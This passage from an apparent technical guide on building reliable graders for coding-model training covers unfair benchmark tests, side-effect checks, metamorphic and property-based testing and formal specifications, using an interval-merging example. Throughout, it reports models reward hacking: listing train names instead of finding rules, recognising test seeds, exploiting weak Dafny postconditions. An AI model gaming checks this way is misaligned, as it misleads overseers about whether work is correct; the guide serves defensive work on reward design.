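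- If it settles the output and the submission is wrong, the input belongs in the test suite.

With `merge`, the first case arises for a reversed interval such as [3, 1]. The correct version shown earlier returns it unchanged, while another programmer's version might raise an error. Neither program is wrong, because the task specifies that the first number is never larger than the second. Unlike most repository tasks, `merge` has exactly one correct list of intervals for every valid input, so a program that differs from a correct reference on valid input is wrong unless the difference is only in format.

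### When tests reject correct solutions

Tests that developers wrote for their own fix share a weakness with the reference solution, because they can require details that only the original developers knew. OpenAI has audited two benchmarks for this problem. The first, SWE-bench Verified, should have been relatively free of it, since three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks before OpenAI kept 500.

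For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a separate team checked every problem they reported. This is the audit that Rajan cites, and the 59.4% of tasks with serious faults in their tests or description break down as follows:

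- 35.5% had *narrow* tests, which enforce a particular implementation and so reject other working solutions.
- 18.8% had *wide* tests, which check for features that the description never mentions.
- 5.1% had other faults.

One task from the code checker Pylint has a test that is too narrow. The task is to show type hints in generated diagrams, but the test file imports `get_annotation`, a function the original developer happened to create. Any solution without a function of that name fails before any tests run. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too broad. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only the last.

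The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one reason a model has trouble. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. This is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or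 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit looked for both false negatives, which come from overly strict tests and misleading or incomplete task descriptions, and false positives, which come from tests that barely cover the requested feature. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%. A builder who relies on agents to review tasks should therefore expect them to overlook weak tests more often than people do. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither could find faults in the rest.

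OpenAI attributes many of these faults to the source of the tasks. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, not to judge other people's solutions, and they often write them after a long discussion that the task description leaves out.

An unfair test can reward a model for memory during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes for Django, the web framework the task used. Training on such a task would strengthen that recall and penalise honest solutions that lack the parameter.

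A single task is often easy to fix. The Pylint task could name the function it requires, or its tests could examine the generated diagram instead. With hundreds of thousands of tasks, builders need an automated filter. *The Verification Horizon* describes a model judge that explores each task's environment and rates whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. When the judge could consult the reference solution, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) against human labels was about 91% on clarity but only 81% on the match between instructions and tests. The match is harder to rate because the judge must work out what the tests check. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks, while results on a third benchmark stayed about the same.

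In the same experiments, tasks that no rollout had solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a builder should read such tasks before treating them as difficult.

### Checking that nothing else changed

Suppose a version of `merge` sorts the caller's list in place before building the output. It returns the right intervals, so it passes every test that checks only the returned value, but code that relied on the list's original order may break. The returned value satisfies the *postcondition*, the formal statement of what must be true of the result when the program finishes, but the program violates the *frame condition*, the requirement that nothing changes except what the task asked to change. To catch this, the grader has to copy the input before the call and compare the caller's list with that copy afterward.

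The risk is greater when agents work in databases and other software with lasting state. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether two benchmarks check for unrequested changes. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps. In WorkArena, they fill in forms and place orders in the workplace software ServiceNow. Abrich took each benchmark's own correct run, made one edit, such as leaving out a step, changing a value or adding something unrequested, and carried out the edited run through the benchmark's normal actions. Before grading, a separate check inspected the stored data to determine what had actually changed.

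One AppWorld task asks the agent to send a payment request to each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests, and an edited version of that run sends the last one twice. The grader checks that only the right tables changed and that old requests are intact. It also matches each new request to the person who owes the money, so the duplicate looks the same as the original, and no test counts the requests.

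Abrich repeated the final action in all 48 AppWorld tasks he studied. The grader accepted 39 of these runs, but in 33 of them the repetition had added nothing to the stored data. The other six were confirmed false positives, one from each of the three versions of the dinner task and the three versions of a task that adds songs to a queue. Abrich then added one *count assertion* to each task's tests. The dinner tests now required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money, and the queue tests required the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs requested. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

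He also tried the new tests on 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the old ones. All 13 passed again, including one that had started playing music without being asked, because a count assertion catches only the errors its author anticipated.

WorkArena did check for unrequested changes, using a script in the web page that records a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it accepted all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. When it ran after every step, it caught extra fields that the agent filled in first, and extra drop-down menus whenever the agent used them. It still missed all eight cases in which the extra field was a text box or a link to another record and the agent filled it in last. Abrich thinks the browser reports a change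 to such a field only when the user leaves it, which here happens when the agent clicks the submit button. A repaired version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

Both graders were much better at checking the requested work. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and in the other nine the omitted field already had the right value. The contrast comes partly from the method, because Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code. Also, 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons produced no usable result. The study therefore shows that these gaps exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

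Separating the agent from the grader would not have helped with the duplicate payment request, since the agent never touches the grader. Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner task, and all three calculate the reward from the test results alone. The duplicate would therefore earn the same reward as the correct run, and training would not discourage it. Agents do make this mistake without being told to. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the same call, and at least six of those 29 left two identical requests. All 29 failed, some because their tests did count the requests. Abrich did not train a model, so it is unknown whether training would make duplicates more common.

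A more general solution is to compare the entire final state with the expected one, as the benchmark τ-bench does with its database. The builder then has to exclude fields that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with several correct final states. In repository tasks, the pass-to-pass tests catch some unintended changes, but only in behaviour that someone had already thought to test.

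### Several oracles can share a mistake

Comparing several oracles may correct the errors of any one of them. Engineers of safety-critical systems tried this with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority answer. The method stayed rare because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can produce many versions cheaply. A builder could grade submissions the same way, accepting one if it agrees with most of several independently written solutions.

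The benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on a share *p* of inputs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on a share

3p² − 2p³

of inputs. With p = 0.001 that is about 3 in a million, which is over 300 times better than a single version. But if half of each version's failures fall on inputs that defeat all three, the majority is wrong on at least 1 input in 2,000. That is only twice as good as one version.

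*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, according to the summary in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). A likely explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical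 independence of failures. A vote can still help when failures overlap, but by less than the simple formula that assumes independence suggests.

Several programmers could easily make the same shared-endpoint mistake in `merge`. If two of three reference versions fail to merge [1, 2] and [2, 3], the vote accepts submissions with the same bug and rejects correct ones.

Knight and Leveson studied human programmers, so applying their result to language models is an inference. When one model family writes both the solutions and the tests, the mistakes are likely to overlap at least as much as those programmers' mistakes did, because the models share training data and habits and may misread an ambiguous task in the same way. A test suite could then pass every solution the family writes because both contain the same misunderstanding. Rajan's review of training data has a similar limitation, which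 he acknowledges. Claude models wrote the scripts that compared the patches and carried out all the reviews, and no person labelled any case. A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 fixes that the first reviewer had judged wrong, but agreement from a person or an unrelated model would be stronger evidence.

The builder can reduce the overlap by having a model or person who has not seen the solution write the tests from the task description. Combining different kinds of oracle probably helps more. A second implementation of `merge` may repeat the endpoint bug, but checking that output intervals never share a point catches it, provided the grader tries an input where two intervals touch.

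## Deriving tests from a specification and running them on fresh inputs

Even a sound oracle cannot reject the four wrong `merge` programs that earned full reward unless the grader runs them on lists where they fail. Software testers have systematic methods for finding such lists, and many of them start from the program's specification, regardless of who writes the program or how it is implemented.

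Testers call this *specification-based testing*. Structural testing instead chooses inputs that exercise every statement or branch of an existing program. This is little use to someone building a grader, who has to finish it before any submissions exist. Training then runs hundreds of different programs on each problem, as He, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *HARDTESTGEN*. Structural tests also miss omissions. If a program has no branch for an interval that lies inside another, exercising all its branches will not reveal that the case is missing.

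### From requirements to test cases

The builder first lists the requirements. `merge` has four. Its output must cover the same points as the input, the output intervals must be in order, and no two of them may share a point. The fourth is the frame condition that `merge` must not change the caller's list.

Next, the builder divides the possible inputs into classes that a correct program should handle in the same way. In 1988, Ostrand and Balcer turned this step into a procedure in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*. The tester identifies *categories*, features of the input or its surroundings that affect the program's behaviour, and splits each category into *choices*. A tool then combines the choices into test descriptions, and the tester adds constraints to limit their number.

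| Category | Choices for `merge` |
|---|---|
| Number of intervals | none, one, two, three or more |
| Order of the list | sorted by start, not sorted |
| Relation between some pair of intervals | gap, shared endpoint, partial overlap, one inside the other |

That makes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. An empty list or a single interval has no order and no pairs, so a constraint reduces these to 1 + 1 + 8 + 8 = 18 classes. The three tests in the original grader cover three of them. The program that doesn't sort fails in an unsorted class, the one that misses shared endpoints fails where two intervals touch, and the one that overwrites the end fails where one interval lies inside another.

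Mistakes such as writing `<` for `<=` show up only at the edge of a class, so the builder tests the edge and a value on each side. After [1, 3], the next interval might be [2, 5], [3, 5] or [4, 5]. A correct program joins [1, 3] with either of the first two but not with the last. A program that treats intervals as sets of whole numbers would wrongly join it with [4, 5] as well.

Finally, the builder notes which requirement each test checks. These notes help the builder find requirements that have no test, which wrong programs may violate and still pass, as well as tests that match no requirement and may reject correct programs. This check would have exposed the Pylint test that imports `get_annotation`.

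### What a finite test suite assumes

Eighteen tests represent an unlimited number of possible lists. In *Testing can be formal, too*, Gaudel (1995) worked out what a tester must assume to justify this. Her specifications consist of axioms, equations that must hold for all values of their variables. Filling in concrete values turns an axiom into a test, and the *exhaustive test set* contains every such test. A program that passes them all satisfies the specification, provided it meets some minimal conditions. In particular, its operations must behave like mathematical functions, so that their results never depend on hidden state left by earlier calls.

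The exhaustive set is usually infinite. To cut it down, the tester makes further assumptions about the program P, and Gaudel describes two common kinds:

- *Uniformity* on a class D of inputs: if P passes the test for any one input in D, it passes for every input in D.
- *Regularity* up to a size k: if P passes for every input of size k or less, it passes for every input.

The 18 classes of `merge` rely on uniformity. Regularity would instead justify testing every list of up to three intervals whose endpoints are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Three intervals have six endpoints, so these six numbers are enough to put the endpoints in every possible order, including ties. There are 21 such intervals and 1 + 21 + 21² + 21³ = 9,724 such lists, which a computer can check quickly. The builder then assumes only that a program that is right about these lists is also right about longer lists and other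 numbers.

Gaudel calls a set of tests together with its assumptions *valid* if, whenever the assumptions hold, every program that passes is correct (no false positives). She calls it *unbiased* if every correct program passes (no false negatives). Avoiding bias is easier, because any selection from the exhaustive set is unbiased. Validity depends on the assumptions. Stronger assumptions allow fewer tests, and a tester who assumes that the program is correct needs none. Gaudel therefore insists that testers never present a test set without its assumptions. A later abstract on the same theory, *Formal Methods for Software Testing*, adds that stated assumptions show where a proof, more tests or instrumentation would help.

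The method worked on real systems. For the door control of an automatic subway, the team derived 254 tests from 25 axioms, some for combinations of events that the certification process had not yet considered. The same strategy would have produced 25,920 tests for one axiom of the speed control, which takes the lowest of four speed limits. Most of those tests were pointless because the order of the three higher limits doesn't matter, so the team chose a coarser division. For a procedure from a nuclear shutdown system, each of five 282-test suites rejected between 96.5% and 97.8% of 1,345 deliberately faulty versions.

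Those faulty versions resembled programmers' accidental mistakes. Uniformity is a reasonable assumption about such mistakes, because someone trying to write `merge` has no reason to treat `[[1,3],[2,6]]` differently from `[[1,3],[2,7]]`. *Proofs from Tests*, a blog post on turning test suites into proofs, likewise describes a test as evidence about a whole class of similar executions. A lookup table treats the tested input differently from the rest of its class, so passing the test is no longer evidence about the other inputs. The EvilGenie programs that solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones violate regularity. A program that changes its behaviour based on how often the grader has called it violates even the minimal conditions.

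Training rewards any program that passes on the inputs the grader uses, which makes programs that pass only on those inputs more likely. When a program has been trained against a known list of inputs, the builder therefore cannot assume that passing on the list means it will pass on other inputs.

The builder can choose the input lists after the program is final, so the program cannot store their answers in advance. If the grader draws a list at random from a class, a program that fails on much of that class will probably fail the test, whether or not it handles every list in the class the same way.

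### Properties and generated inputs

Random inputs have no expected outputs written in advance, so *property-based testing* instead checks a *property*, a statement that must hold for every valid input. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes the best-known early tool for this. In the tool, a property is an ordinary Haskell function that returns true or false. One example states that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. QuickCheck runs the function on 100 random inputs by default and prints any input that makes it false.

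For `merge`, the four requirements together form the property, and the earlier method of checking endpoints and midpoints can test whether the output covers the right points. The grader also needs a *generator*, a program that turns random numbers into valid inputs:

```python
def random_intervals(rng):
    out = []
    for _ in range(rng.randint(0, 8)):
        if out and rng.random() < 0.3:
            start = rng.choice(out)[1]   # touch an earlier interval
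        else:
            start = rng.randint(-50, 50)
        out.append([start, start + rng.randint(0, 10)])
    rng.shuffle(out)
    return out
```

The line that makes intervals touch is important. If the generator drew every endpoint independently from a range of two billion numbers, two intervals would almost never share an endpoint, and the program that misses shared endpoints would keep passing tests.

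Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. Long random lists are rarely sorted, so 43% of the remaining tests used an empty list, and in a similar run only 19 of 100 used a list with more than one element. In a larger program, which matched pairs of symbolic expressions, over 95% of the relevant cases were trivial. The program passed every test, and they write that this gave them a false sense of security. A generator that built suitable pairs directly reduced the trivial share to 20–25%. An environment builder should count how many generated inputs fall into each class before relying on them.

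A random input that exposes a bug is often large and hard to read. *Shrinking* makes it smaller by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail. Claessen and Hughes credit the idea to Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user who added it to the tool. Suppose the program that misses shared endpoints fails on `[[8,9],[-7,3],[-2,0],[3,5]]`. It still fails when shrinking removes `[8,9]` and then `[-2,0]`. The result, `[[-7,3],[3,5]]`, contains only the two intervals that share an endpoint, so the cause is obvious. Shrinking leaves the reward at 0, but it lets a builder who reads failures to find faults in the grader get through many more of them.

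When a property test fails, the property itself may well be wrong. When Claessen and Hughes tested their expression matcher, they found no errors in the program but several in the specification. One "obvious" law was false for circular definitions. In a grader, a false property rejects correct solutions, so the builder should run the reference solution on thousands of generated inputs before training starts.

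### Relations between outputs

When nobody can state a property that identifies the right output, people may still know how the outputs for related inputs should compare. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed making new tests from ones a program has already passed. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network in which every link works in both directions. If the program reports a distance of 34 in a large network, checking that no shorter route exists may be impractical. But the tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again, and it must still report 34.

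A *metamorphic relation* is a required relation between a program's outputs on two or more related inputs. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write the usual form as

r_i(x, y) ⇒ r_o(P(x), P(y)).

Here x is the original input, y is the follow-up input made from it, and P is the program. If the inputs have the relation r_i, the outputs must have the relation r_o. In the route example, r_i means that y swaps the two ends of x, and r_o means that the two distances are equal. The output relation need not be equality. For instance, requiring database search results to meet an additional condition can remove results but cannot add any.

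Metamorphic testing has found bugs that other methods missed. *Metamorphic Testing*, a 2018 review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, describes three faults found in small benchmark programs that testing researchers had studied for two decades, and over 100 found in two widely used C compilers. To find the compiler faults, researchers deleted statements that a program never executes on a given input and checked that the compiled program still behaved the same on that input. In another study, an average of three to six varied relations per program was enough to find at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could. That study covered only six programs, and its faults were not produced by a model rewarded for passing tests.

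Reordering the input to `merge` must not change the output, and adding 10 to every input endpoint must add 10 to every output endpoint. A less obvious relation is that appending an interval that lies inside one already in the list must not change the output. The table shows the results of testing the five wrong programs against all three relations and the ordinary example test, in which `[[1,3],[2,6]]` must give `[[1,6]]`.

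| Wrong program | Reorder | Shift | Append an inner interval | Example test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Always empty | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| No sort | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Shared endpoint missed | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| End overwritten | passes | passes | fails | passes |

A program that always returns `[]` satisfies every relation, because an empty list stays empty however the grader reorders or shifts the input. One ordinary input-output example with a non-empty expected output is enough to reject it.

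The lookup table fails only if the grader starts from an input in the table. If the grader shifts `[[1,3],[2,6]]` by 10, the new list `[[11,13],[12,16]]` is not in the table, so the program returns `[]` instead of `[[11,16]]`. If the grader starts from a random list, the program returns `[]` for both the original and the shifted list, and passes. The builder should therefore apply the relations to the tests the agent can see as well as to random inputs.

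Some wrong programs pass the checks in all four columns. One such program returns a single interval, from the smallest start to the largest end. It satisfies all three relations and gives `[[1,6]]` for the example, but it turns `[[1,2],[5,7]]` into `[[1,7]]`. Metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so they work best alongside ordinary examples and any properties the builder can check directly.

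### Renaming a problem to expose shortcuts

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a relation of this kind to catch models that fit the test cases, then built it into the reward. Their tasks describe a set of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary checker runs the rule on the given trains and compares the labels. A model can pass this check without finding any pattern by listing the eastbound trains (train 0, train 3 and so on).

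To detect this, the researchers rename every train and car, leave colours and other attributes alone, and check the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer match any train. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. This also catches disguised lists, such as a formula that looks like a rule but refers to particular cars by name.

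On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 4. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and over 80 at high. Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder half of the tasks. The models that the researchers believe had no reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took none. But two OLMo models that did have such training also took none, and OpenAI has not published how it trained its models. This comparison alone is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

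A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renamed check, and scored both copies with both checkers throughout. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250, after which the ordinary score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one small model and one kind of logic puzzle, so the size of the gap may not carry over to software.

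The idea carries over wherever names are arbitrary. A grader can renumber the nodes of a graph, or give the customers in a database new identifiers, and translate the expected answer to match. The builder must first check that the names don't otherwise affect the answer. For example, if the program should list customers alphabetically, new names change the correct order.

### A pipeline for contest problems

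Writing generators by hand for thousands of tasks is impractical. He and colleagues automated the work for programming contests and produced tests for 26,600 problems. Their pipeline, HardTestGen, had GPT-4o write most of the inputs indirectly, by writing programs that generate them, because models make mistakes when they write out large inputs themselves. It produces four kinds of input:

- 10 small inputs that the model writes directly, in the style of the examples in the problem.
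- 20 random inputs from a generator that respects the stated types and ranges.
- For problems with only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, 10 inputs for each answer in place of those 20. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no".
- Inputs aimed at wrong or slow solutions. The model describes several flawed programs, works out when each would fail, and writes a generator for each of those situations, which the pipeline runs 10 times.

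The model also writes a validator, which discards any input that breaks the problem's rules, as a reversed interval would in `merge`.

The expected outputs come from up to eight solutions by human programmers. The pipeline keeps a problem's tests only if two of these solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For 25.4% of the problems, more than one output can be correct, so the model writes a special function to compare outputs. The whole process costs an average of $0.23 per problem.

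Inputs that expose slow programs matter because a contest solution must also finish in time. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which is fast on random trees, because they are shallow, but very slow on a tree that forms one long chain. Timeouts accounted for 30.0% of the wrong programs that models wrote, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. For `merge`, a program that compares every interval with every other would finish quickly on eight intervals but stall on 100,000. If the grader enforces a time limit, the task description should state how large the inputs can be.

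To measure the quality of the tests, the researchers collected programs from three models for 1,253 problems and used official tests or the contest websites to determine which were correct. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. The *hacked share* is one minus the precision, which is the share of rewarded programs that are wrong. The table gives averages across difficulty levels for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest of the three models. TACO and CodeContests are older datasets.

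| Tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% |
| HardTestGen, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| The same plus random inputs from generators | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| The same plus inputs aimed at flawed programs | 79.2% | 91.7% |

Each addition rejected many more wrong programs and hardly any correct ones. On the hardest problems, 44% of the accepted programs were still wrong (55.9% precision). HardTestGen's advantage depends on who wrote the programs. On human submissions, TACO had slightly higher precision (81.5% against 79.1%), although it rejected far more correct solutions.

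He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. On 105 new problems, the original model solved 38.5% on a single attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with HardTestGen's raised it to 39.4%. Given ten attempts, the model trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1% and the one trained with HardTestGen's solved 64.8%. With so few problems, the single-attempt difference could easily be chance, though the ten-attempt difference is larger. HardTestGen also needs trusted solutions and programs that read one input and print one output, so it does not transfer directly to repository tasks.

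### Drawing inputs at grading time

HardTestGen's finished tests are a fixed list, but a builder who keeps the generators can run them again for every grading. A random generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same inputs. A seed written into the test file therefore offers no protection, and Rajan found a patch that recognised its test's seeds. The grader should draw the seed outside the sandbox once the submission is final, and record it so that the builder can reproduce any failure.

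The grader should test all rollouts in a group on the same inputs. Otherwise, one of two equally flawed programs might pass and receive a higher advantage just because its inputs were easier. The grader can draw the seed for these inputs after the whole group has finished, or draw it earlier and keep it where no agent can reach it.

Fresh inputs also change how the remaining grading errors affect training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that a fixed suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error never averages out. Zhang contrasts this with an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors, redrawn on each attempt, did little harm at rates of up to 15%. When the inputs change with each grading, a program whose bug shows up on many inputs may pass once but will fail most later gradings. The 15% figure doesn't apply directly to missed bugs,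 because the errors in that experiment affected both correct and incorrect programs, while a missed bug only helps incorrect ones. A program whose bug shows up on one input in a million will still pass nearly every time, so the grader should also run a fixed set of boundary cases.

Random inputs lead to more *flaky* tests, which give different verdicts on the same program. A large input may exceed the time limit only when the machine is busy, or a generator may occasionally produce an input the task doesn't cover. Running the reference solution on many seeds under the same load as in training will expose most of these problems, and the builder can then loosen the limit or fix the generator.

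Retrying a failed test until it passes is a poor remedy, because it helps unreliable programs most. A program that gives the right answer half the time has a seven in eight chance of passing within three tries. It is safer to set the number of runs in advance and require the program to pass them all.

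## Using formal specifications and proofs as the reward

Even a grader that draws many inputs tests a program on only a tiny share of the lists users might supply, but a proof can cover all of them. The builder writes the requirements as logical formulas, the model submits a program with a proof that it meets them, and a proof checker decides the reward. A lookup table can't pass, and neither can a program that fails on one input in a million. But the reward is only as good as the formulas, and models in training have learned to exploit weak ones.

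### What a proof checker establishes

A formal specification has two main parts. The *precondition* P(x) describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the postcondition Q(x, y) describes which outputs y are correct for an input x. To verify a program C is to prove that

for every input x, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x)).

On an input that violates the precondition, the program may do anything. Here is a specification of `merge` in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

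```dafny
predicate Covers(s: seq<(real, real)>, p: real) {
  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && s[i].0 <= p <= s[i].1
}

method Merge(s: seq<(real, real)>) returns (r: seq<(real, real)>)
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i].0 <= s[i].1
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |r| ==> r[i].0 <= r[i].1
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i].1 < r[j].0
  ensures forall p: real :: Covers(r, p) <==> Covers(s, p)
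```

The `requires` line is the precondition that no input interval is reversed, and the three `ensures` lines form the postcondition. The first `ensures` line rules out reversed intervals in the output. The second requires every interval to end before the later ones start, so the output is sorted and disjoint. The third requires the output to cover exactly the same points as the input. Dafny sequences cannot change in place, so the frame condition holds automatically.

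If the specification required only that the output be sorted and disjoint, a program that always returns `[]` would verify, because an empty list has no intervals to overlap or be out of order. Adding the third `ensures` line rules this program out and leaves exactly one correct output for every input. Small changes would allow more than one correct output again. Without the first `ensures` line, a program could append [9, 8], which contains no points. If the specification used whole numbers instead of real ones, [1, 4] would be an acceptable result for [1, 2] and [3, 4], since no whole number lies between 2 and 3.

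Dafny breaks the claim into *proof obligations*, smaller statements that must all hold, and passes them to an automatic solver. For a loop, the solver usually needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For `merge`, the invariant is that after the first k sorted intervals, the output is sorted and disjoint and covers exactly the points of those k intervals. The proof then goes as follows:

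1. At the start, k is 0 and both lists are empty, so the invariant holds.
2. Let the next interval be [start, end]. Because the input is sorted, the last output interval begins at or before `start`.
3. If `start` lies beyond the end of that last interval, the program appends the new one, and the two share no point.
4. Otherwise the two overlap or touch. Together they cover everything from the beginning of the last interval to the larger of the two ends, which is exactly what the program stores.
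5. After the final interval, the invariant is the postcondition.

Each of the three plausible bugs breaks one of these steps. If the program doesn't sort, step 2 fails. If it uses `<` instead of `<=`, it appends an interval that touches the last one, so step 3 fails. If it overwrites the end, it can lose points, so step 4 fails. The verifier rejects all three programs without running them.

Verus does similar work for Rust programs, and Nagini for Python programs. In Lean, a person or a model builds the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

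Verifiers also reject correct programs. If a model writes a correct `merge` but leaves out the invariant, the solver may not complete the proof, in which case the reward is 0. Better solvers can reduce these false negatives but not eliminate them.

### Specifications that any program satisfies

Suppose someone adds two preconditions to `merge`, one requiring more than five intervals and the other fewer than three. No list satisfies both, so P(x) is false for every input and the implication P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x)) is true whatever the program does. Such a specification is called *vacuous*, and all five wrong versions of `merge` would pass verification against it.

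A specification can pass verification even when its preconditions reject every valid input. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested Houdini, an older tool that proposes many conditions for a Java method and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. Among Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input. Yet Houdini had the highest verification rate of the methods compared, 94.2% on one benchmark.

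Testing only the postcondition does not reveal a precondition that rejects required inputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct test output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition accepted none of the required inputs.

Misu and colleagues also measured how often verified specifications are too weak. They scored almost 15,000 verified specifications that Houdini, Daikon and six language models had produced for existing Java methods. For each method, they took five correct input-output pairs and up to five wrong outputs per input, then used the verifier to prove whether the specification accepted or rejected each one. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Another 25.7% scored zero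 on every metric, either because they had no postcondition or because the model had changed the program. With one combination of prompt and model, 255 methods counted as verified even though the model had returned them with no specification.

Two human raters agreed with the adequacy verdict on 67 of 100 specifications, so the 35.6% is a rough figure. Most of the language models tested are also well behind current ones. The result still shows that a high verification rate is weak evidence of good specifications. A model that writes both the specification and the program can choose something easy to prove, so the builder should supply the specification and keep it fixed.

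### What a model learned from weak specifications

A fixed specification can still be weak, as Tan (2026) found in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny, each with a specification and an empty method to fill in. A program that verified received a reward of 1, one that only compiled received 0.1, and anything else received 0. The grader also gave 0 to programs that changed the specification or switched verification off. The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

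Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out problems that the run had logged. The postcondition for a problem about packing cowbells required only a non-negative result, so the model returned 0. Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

The farm program is correct, so this is closer to answer retrieval than to a false positive. Dafny can mark a helper as "ghost" so that the specification can use it and the compiled program can't, though the model could still copy the formula. The `merge` specification avoids the problem because it describes the right output without showing how to compute it.

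The partial credit for compiling also affected what the model learned. If only one of eight attempts compiles and none verifies, the one that compiles gets the highest advantage. When the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, that advantage is about 2.6, the same as if the reward were 1 instead of 0.1. Tan saw the model settle on short templates that compiled.

Five problems are too few to establish how much of the improvement came from exploits. Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well each specification matched its description, and how much of the solution it revealed, and he kept 1,149 of them. Held-out reward in a new run peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, which explains part of the drop.

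In a last experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. Training raised the share of held-out problems it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan mainly compares this result with the 9.7% from the filtered run, but that figure includes partial credit and comes from a smaller model with one attempt. Almost all the successes came on the first attempt, so the model learned to write better first drafts but hardly learned to repair failed proofs.

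### Testing the specification

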